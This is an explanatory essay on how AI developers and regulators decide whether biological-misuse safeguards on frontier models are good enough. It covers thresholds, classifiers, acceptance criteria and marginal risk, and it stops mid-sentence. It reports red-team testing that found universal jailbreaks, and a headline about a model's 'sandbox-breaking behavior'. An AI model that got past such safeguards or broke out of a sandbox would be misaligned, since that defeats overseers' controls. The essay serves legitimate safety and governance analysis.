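# When safeguards against biological misuse of AI models are good enough

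## From a dangerous capability to a release decision

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about biology. Knowledge that helps a researcher design a vaccine can also help someone build a biological weapon, and since 2025 several developers have treated their strongest models as if they might provide that help. They still release these models, relying on safeguards, which are any measures that make a model's dangerous capability harder to misuse. Examples include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, banning abusive accounts and checking who a customer is.

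Safeguards sometimes fail, so a person or committee has to decide whether a model that has crossed a threshold for biological capability can be released despite the remaining risk, which is called the residual risk. The hard part is deciding how low that risk must be and how to tell whether it is that low.

### The steps that lead to a release

The release decision comes late in a series of steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the end. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows most of these steps. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. ChatGPT agent was a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code by itself.

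The release decision starts with capability tests. OpenAI ran many of them on a "helpful-only" copy of the model, one that does not refuse requests, to learn what an attacker could do with the model if every safeguard failed. The tests included question sets on virology and laboratory troubleshooting, and biosecurity specialists also spent hours probing the model by hand. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better prompting or extra training might reveal more.

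The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The wording differs between companies, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, found a common core. As its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes it, a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

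The Forum gives a practical reason for basing the threshold on capability rather than risk, which is what people actually care about. A risk threshold would name an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, but nobody can estimate those reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability is a compromise, and a model can cross the threshold without anyone knowing how probable an attack has become, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials. The word "significantly" also has no agreed meaning. For these reasons, the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards.

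To choose safeguards, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route, and where the AI would help. OpenAI's threat model covered both novices and experts working with known threats, and OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep coming back to the model over weeks or months. Because an attacker would need many answers, it designed its whole defence around preventing a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain.

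The next tests measure how well the safeguards work on the protected product. They are separate from the capability tests because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request may still be very capable if somebody gets past the refusals. On the hardest prompts written by specialist testers, OpenAI's refusal training alone produced a safe response about 88% of the time. The automated monitor behind it caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a set of deliberately difficult examples. These figures don't give the failure rate of the whole system, even if the two miss rates are multiplied, because the examples differed and an attack that gets past one layer may also be good at getting past the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven, but had not yet given the institute the updated system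 for another round when it published the card.

The tests do not settle how much risk remains, known as the residual risk. OpenAI conceded that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release. It then applied its acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding when residual risk is low enough to proceed. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also declined to set one, arguing in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that there are no solid real-world statistics to base it on. An internal advisory group at OpenAI read a longer, unpublished report on the safeguards and found them sufficient, and OpenAI released the product.

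Monitoring after release keeps producing evidence about whether the decision was right. For example, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the people Anthropic blocked were scientists. This raises doubts about a threshold built around novices, though a handful of detected cases doesn't show how many went undetected.

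Evidence after release can also lead a developer to loosen safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the model's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic kept the filters on virology and toxicology. A change that large is in effect a new release decision about the same model.

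### Kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by what they do. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing certain documents from the training data, though the same knowledge may make the model useful for vaccine work. Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but this works less well for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Detection and intervention includes longer-term monitoring of accounts and classifiers, which are separate programs that read questions and answers and block the harmful ones. These measures catch legitimate scientists as well as attackers. Access control limits who may use which abilities. It includes trusted access, which means fewer restrictions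 for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The last group is mostly outside the developer's control. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and AI developers can pass them information about threats.

The Forum argues for using several of these safeguards together because each is imperfect, and it says they should fail for different reasons. If they all fail for the same reason, five layers may protect little better than one. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND, an American research organisation, also holds that no single safeguard is enough, and its proposed layers include screening of precursor materials and deterrence. No AI company can supply those two alone, and they matter more as time passes, because capable models become cheaper to train and one developer's filters don't prevent misuse of a rival model released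 without any.

### How release came to rest on safeguards

For years developers made little use of these procedures, because they could say that their models were not capable enough to require them. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed it and the company had put the required stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that year on the basis of low capability.

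When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for stronger protections, though it had not established that the model had. It therefore switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. It also notes that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to the threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic kept open the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

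OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, its first launch treated as "High" capability in biology (Transformer, *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*). High is the company's threshold for meaningful help to novices with known threats. OpenAI too said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold. It reasoned that each new model improved only a little on the last, but that the last was already close to the threshold and enough small improvements would eventually take a model past it. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution.

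By August 2025 Google DeepMind and xAI had made similar statements, according to the AI Lab Watch blog's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). AI Lab Watch argues that the companies' earlier test results never supported the claim that their models lacked dangerous abilities, so the risk may have risen before the companies announced it. It credits Anthropic and OpenAI with decent published evidence for their new claims, but says this falls short of a full safety case (a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a stated use). It found almost no information from DeepMind about its safeguards, and it calls xAI's claims dubious. These are one critic's judgements from 2025, but any company that says its model lacks dangerous abilities needs good capability tests to support that claim. If it says instead that the model may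 have those abilities but safeguards will prevent their misuse, it also needs good safeguards and evidence that they work.

A year later the arrangement is routine. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, its term for the ability to help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and releases it with expanded biological safeguards. It does not treat the model as having CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. The release therefore depends on safeguards for known weapons, but still relies on the older argument, that the model isn't capable enough, for novel ones. That judgement also depends on where Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons, which it revised during 2026 (*Risk Report*, 2026).

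Anthropic now also releases the same model with two levels of safeguards. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable is for everybody and Mythos is for customers in trusted access programmes. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic wrote that having strong safeguards on Fable "allows us to make it available to all users".

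Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes the blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But a laxer filter would also block fewer requests, so the drop doesn't show that the classifiers have improved. The share of harmful requests that now get through would settle the question.

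### Three assumptions

OpenAI gave three main reasons for accepting the risk of an undiscovered jailbreak in ChatGPT agent: finding one would be hard, people who tried might be caught and banned, and the company could respond quickly to any that became public. Anthropic's plan for Opus 4 has nearly the same parts. Any claim that safeguards are good enough depends on some version of these assumptions.

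Misuse effort is the time, money and skill an attacker needs to get useful help from the model despite its safeguards. If it is low, the safeguards do little more than inconvenience attackers. Detectability is the chance that somebody notices misuse, or a new way past the safeguards, in time to act. If that chance is poor, an attacker can use one jailbreak for months while the developer believes the safeguards are holding. Remediation means repairing a failed safeguard or withdrawing access. Noticing a problem does not help if remediation takes longer than the attacker needs.

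All of this assumes that building a weapon takes weeks or months of repeated help. Anthropic expected to make many repairs in one to ten days, which is fast by comparison, but it expected to need weeks to months to repair a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack. It acknowledged that even a short exchange might give a non-expert substantial help, but provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it thought them less likely. If it is wrong about that, detection and repair will often come too late, and safety will depend almost entirely on how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

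### The comparison with drugs and medical devices

Medical regulators have made similar decisions for decades. A cancer drug can damage healthy tissue and a pacemaker can fail inside a patient, but regulators approve both when they judge that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. They have to record their reasons in a benefit-risk assessment, so outsiders can see which risks they accepted and on what evidence. Because people deliberately abuse some drugs, such as opioids, regulators have also had to consider how hard a product is to tamper with, which is similar to asking how much effort it takes to misuse an AI model.

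The comparison is limited because a drug company cannot approve its own drug, whereas AI developers have largely made their own release decisions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring outside testing and letting regulators block releases whose risk they find unacceptable.

The evidence is also thinner than in medicine, where clinical trials measure harms in real patients. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can run the equivalent test for biological misuse, because it would mean having someone build a weapon. In the same article, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says scientists have not reached a consensus on how large the risk is. Medical device makers face a milder form of the testing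 problem, since some failures are too rare to turn up in any trial and engineers have to estimate them from bench tests and the history of similar products.

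## What counts as acceptable risk in company policies and AI law

A developer has to decide how much harm counts and what likelihood of that harm is acceptable before calling a model's residual risk acceptable. Company policies and AI laws often put a figure on the harm, but they mostly leave the acceptable likelihood to judgement, and this is what people disagree about.

Even the figures for harm vary a lot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the ChatGPT agent decision, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, sets a much lower bar and covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Anthropic aims its threshold for novel weapons at events at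 least as bad as COVID-19, but for known weapons it refers only to "catastrophic damages" without giving a figure.

An attack that killed 300 people would therefore count in OpenAI's legal document but fall short of severe harm in its main policy. OpenAI set the higher bar on purpose, so that the worst risks get the most attention, and it notes that its other safety work covers lesser harms. An acceptance criterion must also account for how likely the harm is. Suppose one model creates a 1-in-10 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, and another creates a 1-in-10-million chance of the same attack. Both create a risk of severe harm, so the definition alone is no basis for releasing one and holding back the other.

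Rules that do deal with likelihood take several logical forms, and most developers use more than one.

### A ceiling on expected harm

The most complete rule would cap expected harm. A developer could release a model only if Σ pᵢhᵢ ≤ L, where pᵢ is the yearly probability of attack type i with the safeguards in place, hᵢ is the number of deaths it would cause, and L is the most expected deaths a year the developer will accept. For example, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people adds two expected deaths a year. The developer also has to say whether pᵢ is the total probability of an attack or only the increase its model causes.

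A developer could clearly fail a test like this, and critics could argue about each probability separately. But nobody has good values for the probabilities, which is why the Frontier Model Forum preferred thresholds based on capability. The sum can also be the same for very different risks. A 1-in-50-million chance of an attack that kills 100 million people comes to two expected deaths a year as well. Anyone who thinks a global catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years would want a stricter limit for the largest attacks, but the estimates for those attacks have the least evidence behind them.

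Google DeepMind comes closest to this language. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches a threshold for biological weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources help "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". DeepMind doesn't quantify "severe scale" or the additional harm it would tolerate. It uses this threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but relies on an internal review of a safety case to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

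According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from biological and chemical risks, which it could compare with a risk ceiling. But it sets out no such ceiling, so a reader can't tell what estimate would have stopped a release. Turning a capability threshold into expected harm would also require an estimate of the risk before safeguards, which is itself difficult to make.

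### A number that stands in for the risk

Because a developer can't measure the probability of an attack, it can instead set a limit on something it can measure. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, did this in its 2025 risk management framework, where the criterion for deployment is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This criterion is very clear, since an auditor with the same questions could rerun the test and show that the model had failed, if it had.

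It is much less clear what passing would mean for safety. If every attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, somebody who rephrased a question 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer, and 45 attempts would raise the chance to about 90%. But real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses almost everybody but answers anyone with a universal jailbreak could have the same average on a test set as one that occasionally answers at random. The result also depends on the choice of questions, because adding easy ones lowers the rate without making the model safer. One answer that gets an attacker past a real obstacle could matter more than many that repeat a textbook.

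When OpenAI selects safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, it is supposed to choose a way to measure how well each one works and "an efficacy threshold", but the framework doesn't state those thresholds. Publishing them next to results such as the 88% and 84% scores for ChatGPT agent would at least let outsiders see whether a safeguard had passed OpenAI's own test. They would still need evidence that passing makes an attack less likely, because a rate that falls from 5% to 1% is encouraging but may not slow a determined attacker at all.

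### A reasoned argument

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rely on written arguments. OpenAI's requirement is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. To minimise a risk is to make it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier, so how strict the requirement is depends on where the company stops.

The *Preparedness Framework* sets out a procedure for deciding whether the risk of a release is acceptable. Staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They write a Safeguards Report containing the evidence, an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs that report against the model's capabilities, the threat model and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards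 insufficient and suggest changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

In its Safeguards Report, OpenAI might argue that attackers can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them soon enough, or that the people with access won't misuse it. The monitoring claim requires stopping attackers before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame". This is circular, because the procedure was meant to explain what is acceptable.

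OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk", but acceptable risk and sufficient safeguards are defined only in terms of each other. The framework does include a useful commitment to record why OpenAI considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. A later reviewer could check whether any of those changes had happened.

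OpenAI also commits to "appropriate safety margins". Its example is treating a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold when the company can't rule this out. This adds a margin by bringing in safeguards earlier than the evidence requires, but it only guards against underestimating the model's capabilities. If OpenAI overestimates its safeguards, treating the model as dangerous won't help much, because the decision to release depends on those same safeguards.

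In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company still didn't discuss what level of assurance would suffice. It found the omission especially worrying because OpenAI can choose among several kinds of claim. The criticism is fair, because requiring a report is stronger than requiring nothing but does little to define how convincing the report has to be.

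Anthropic is more definite about what the argument should conclude. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, a developer whose model can help with known weapons should make "a strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the product or stealing the model's parameters. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case that jailbreaks can't get around the safeguards "reliably" and "sustainably". Reviewers can apply that wording, since a jailbreak that keeps working for months would count heavily against the developer, while one lucky answer would not.

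The word "significantly" is vague because the text doesn't specify whether the increase in risk should be judged in relative or absolute terms. If a model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the chance would be ten times higher but still small. That increase would be significant in relative terms but might not be in absolute terms.

Anthropic also considers benefits when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Its Risk Reports, which cover the models it has trained or deployed, are supposed to give its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. Under this test, unlike one that sets a fixed limit on risk, the same residual risk could be acceptable for a model that speeds up vaccine research but unacceptable for one that does little good.

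### As far as a company can manage

Anthropic wrote the strong-argument standard as a recommendation for the whole industry. Its promises about what it will do by itself are more limited, which is a large change from its earlier policy. The May 2025 version committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment applied whatever its competitors did.

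Version 3, introduced in February 2026, replaced it. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now lists the protections it expects to achieve regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

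The company's own column resembles a rule used in other safety fields, which is to reduce risk as far as practicable. European medical device law has a version worded "as far as possible". Under this rule, nobody needs to estimate the probability of an attack to see that a practicable safeguard is missing, and a company has to keep improving even when the risk is already low. But the rule measures effort, not the remaining risk. If the best available safeguards are poor, a developer can do everything practicable and still release a very dangerous model. Competition makes this worse, because a delay starts to look impracticable if it would lose a company its place in the market.

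For known weapons, the two columns are nearly the same. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard, although it makes no guarantee against attackers who adapt. For novel weapons, the columns differ. The recommended standard is that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 package to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations for spotting and responding to the most worrying threats. It could carry out that plan in full and still fall short of the standard it recommends. This gap has mattered less in practice while Anthropic has judged its models to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but it would matter as soon as a model crossed that threshold.

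Anthropic makes further commitments to stay in line with the industry standard when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a reasonable answer to the competition problem, but it means that the strictest commitments apply only when everyone is being careful.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's conduct on AI policy, objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including very aggressive biology filtering and the delay of Mythos. Those choices are decent evidence of how the company behaves, but they don't commit it to similar choices in the future. An acceptance criterion is supposed to hold even when the company would rather not make the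 sacrifice. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

### No worse than what came before

Some rules compare a new model with one whose risk the company has already accepted, instead of defining an acceptable level of risk. If the new model is no more dangerous, the company can accept its risk too. Anthropic takes a similar approach to known weapons, promising classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it introduced with its ASL-3 protections.

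The promise is easier to check than most because testers can run the same attacks against the old and new filters and see which hold up better. Anthropic also names the initial classifiers as the baseline, which prevents the standard from slipping a little with every version. But the comparison covers only safeguards, and the risk also depends on the model. Suppose that 1% of serious attempts get past the filters both before and after an upgrade, but the new model doubles the chance that one of those attempts leads to a weapon. The risk would then double even though the filters are as robust as before.

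OpenAI allows a similar shortcut. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers a new or updated release if the model might reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. OpenAI expects that most releases may need few new safeguards or tests. This is sensible for a minor update, since repeating months of work would add little. But a mistake in the original report carries over to every release that relies on it. Showing that a model is about as safe as its predecessor is enough only if the predecessor's safety has been justified.

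### The argument over marginal risk

A developer can also consider marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what other models and tools already create. If an attacker can already download an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards, strict filters on a new product won't stop that attacker, but they will still get in the way of scientists. A developer that looked only at total risk would blame the new product for a danger that would exist without it.

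Comparing a release's risk with the background risk correctly shows what that one decision changes, but it can fail badly as a rule for a series of decisions, because each release becomes part of the background against which the company or its rivals measure the next. If each release may raise the yearly probability of an attack by up to 10% over its level just before, ten releases could make that probability about 2.6 times as high, even though every one of them passed the test.

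Another problem is that the risk a model adds depends on the order of release. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the first to release adds nearly all the risk and the second adds almost none. If both are about to release, each can argue that its own model makes no difference because the other's is coming anyway. Each argument would be valid on its own, but if both companies acted on them, they would create a danger for which neither accepts responsibility.

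OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must share information to show that its safeguards are still more protective.

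The public admission is the best part, because it at least lets outsiders object. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is weaker than it looks, because almost any safeguard would meet it if that developer released a model with none. The condition about overall risk applies to one adjustment at a time, so it doesn't rule out a series of small increases.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't require a public admission when the group makes this ordinary judgement. The framework doesn't specify when considering rivals becomes an adjustment that OpenAI must announce, so two committees could reach the same decision and disagree about whether the public should be told.

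Fixed baselines are a partial remedy, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use them to define dangerous capability. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases don't change either baseline, so a dangerous model still counts as dangerous when competing models are just as dangerous. The same approach would work for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A developer could report the increase in risk since a fixed year alongside the marginal risk of its latest release, so that readers could also see how much risk has accumulated over successive releases.

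Calculating marginal risk also depends on knowing what other companies have done. OpenAI admitted in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Without that information, a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate how dangerous its rivals' products are, because its own release then appears to add less risk.

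### What the law sets and what it leaves open

The European Union has gone furthest in making developers state a criterion for acceptable risk. The safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, or other suitable criteria, and explain how they use these to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with the release as planned.

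The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the risk assessment and in the effectiveness of safeguards. This is broader than OpenAI's example, which concerns only uncertainty about capability. But the Code lets the developer decide how large the margin should be and what level to measure it from. In response, OpenAI defined three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, and the upper two closely repeat its existing High and Critical thresholds. The tiers describe what a model can do, so OpenAI still has to judge how much risk is acceptable once a model reaches one of them.

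California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's summary of this threshold mentions deaths but omits serious injuries, which could make a large difference in an outbreak that many people survive. The law gives no guide to likelihood beyond "foreseeable and material." Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and review their safeguards before deployment, but no level of risk automatically blocks a release.

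New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. The version that state lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have gone further and prohibited releases that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This standard was also vague, but courts and regulators, rather than the company, would have had the final say on what was unreasonable, as they do in many other areas of law.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted voluntary guidance on misuse, called NIST AI 800-1. It advises developers to decide how much misuse risk they will tolerate, without specifying a level, and to manage that risk before they deploy a model.

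| Text | Harm it names | Test for acceptance | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI, case by case |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | COVID-19 scale for novel weapons, no figure for known ones | Strong argument that attackers are not "significantly more likely" to succeed (industry recommendation) | Anthropic, case by case |
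| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | "Severe scale", no figure | Adequate safety case | DeepMind, case by case |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Not part of the test | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | xAI, in advance |
| EU Code of Practice | No casualty figure | Developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | Developer, which must justify it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | Developer |
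| NIST AI 800-1 | No casualty figure | Developer's own tolerance for risk | Developer |

Only xAI's rule includes a published numerical threshold that a model could fail, and that threshold measures the model's answers rather than harm. The legal definitions have led companies to keep separate documents for their own policies and for legal compliance. Anthropic states that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that it addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it likewise described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. A risk large enough to matter in law may therefore receive less attention in the policy that guides the company's decisions.

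### Should the criterion be a number?

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, thinks the missing numbers are a serious failing. In late 2025 it graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common weaknesses was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated amount of risk the company will accept. The grades assess what companies wrote down, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's safeguards are weak, but it does mean that outsiders can't tell when the company has broken its own rule.

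The main argument for numerical thresholds is that auditors can check them. If a developer commits in advance to a yearly probability below 1 in 100,000, an auditor can ask for the estimate, challenge its inputs and conclude that the model fails. Numbers also make it easier to compare companies and notice disagreements. Without them, two experts may both call a risk "low" without realizing that one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million.

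The argument against numerical limits is that the figures may be little more than guesses. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and Anthropic gave the lack of solid statistics as its reason for not setting a number in 2025. A precise limit can then do harm, because analysts who know that the answer must be below 1 in 100,000 can usually find a reasonable-looking assumption that gets them there, and readers can't tell from the final figure how much that assumption mattered.

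A company making an argument can say more openly which parts rest on tests, which rest on expert opinion and where nobody knows. Anthropic defends its use of arguments by saying that it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. But it also acknowledges the drawback that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A determined author can nearly always produce an argument, and a reviewer who finds it unconvincing has no fixed standard for saying that it has failed.

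OpenAI has faced the same difficulty with training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Two months later it proposed that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing successive capability thresholds. It favoured basing the thresholds on a statistical score for how well a model predicts text, but accepted that interpreting the safeguards requirement would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

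The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a probability estimate is useless without an argument to support it, and any argument needs a standard of proof. A developer that can't defend a single number could still publish a range and the highest upper bound it would accept. If it can't defend a range either, it could state before testing which results would make it withhold the model, such as outside testers finding a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. Tests could then show that the developer's safety argument fails, though they wouldn't measure the probability of an attack.

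Either kind of criterion also has to stay fixed long enough to matter. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and another in July. The May revision changed the threshold for novel biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Many of the changes were minor, and Anthropic kept a public log of them. Still, a company that changes a threshold while its models are approaching it has to show that the old threshold was wrong and not just inconvenient.

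In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level, and that it expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached it. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its model Astra might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to "evolve" the framework. By then it had paused a significant amount of work on Astra, while other training and evaluation continued under stricter security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was in progress. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and announced stronger safeguards for its release.

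The April 2025 framework has the same halt for biology. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous novel threat would trigger it. OpenAI would then have to set a safety standard while holding a finished or half-finished product that it wanted to release. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block releases would take part of that decision away from developers, and as Mathur describes it, regulators could also block internal training. The five principles behind the proposal don't include a level of acceptable risk, so regulators would still have to decide when to block a model.

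## Estimating the risk before safeguards

Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 people who try to get help with a biological weapon. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm those people could have done with the unprotected model. If the expected harm was 1,000 deaths a year, the 1% who get through still account for about ten. If it was one death a century, the safeguards prevent almost no deaths and may hinder vaccine researchers too much to be worthwhile. In both cases, the remaining risk would probably be somewhat higher than 1% of the original, because people who can get past safeguards are likely to be more capable than people who can't. To judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, a developer therefore needs to estimate the harm the model would cause without them, as well as how often they fail.

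### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate risk by multiplying three quantities:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attacks people attempt in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average number of casualties from a successful attack. Their product is the expected harm from the previous section, with the yearly probability of an attack split into N and P.

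Baseline risk is the same product in a world without the model. If the subscript 0 marks that world and 1 marks a world with the unprotected model, the uplift in expected harm is:

N₁P₁H₁ − N₀P₀H₀

A model can increase any of the three quantities. It might encourage people who would never have tried, help those who do try to succeed, or make a successful attack worse. Nearly all the experiments so far measure something related to P. A finding that AI doesn't help novices with a task doesn't show whether more people would attempt an attack once they believed that AI could help them.

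How a developer releases a model also affects the risk. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower for restricted access and can be higher for an open-weight model.

All of these quantities depend on the attacker, so the paper sorts attackers into four tiers: novices with a basic science education, semi-skilled people with about a master's degree, expert teams with doctorates and a laboratory, and state programmes. The novice tier matches the company thresholds for known weapons (CB-1 and High), and the expert tier matches those for novel ones (CB-2 and Critical). Neither set of thresholds covers state programmes. An average over all the tiers would hide large differences, because a model that explains the basics well could help a novice enormously and be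 useless to an expert.

### A chain of stages

To estimate P, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, which in general terms are planning, obtaining materials, two stages of technical work, delivery and avoiding detection. The attacker has to complete all of them, so the chance of success is:

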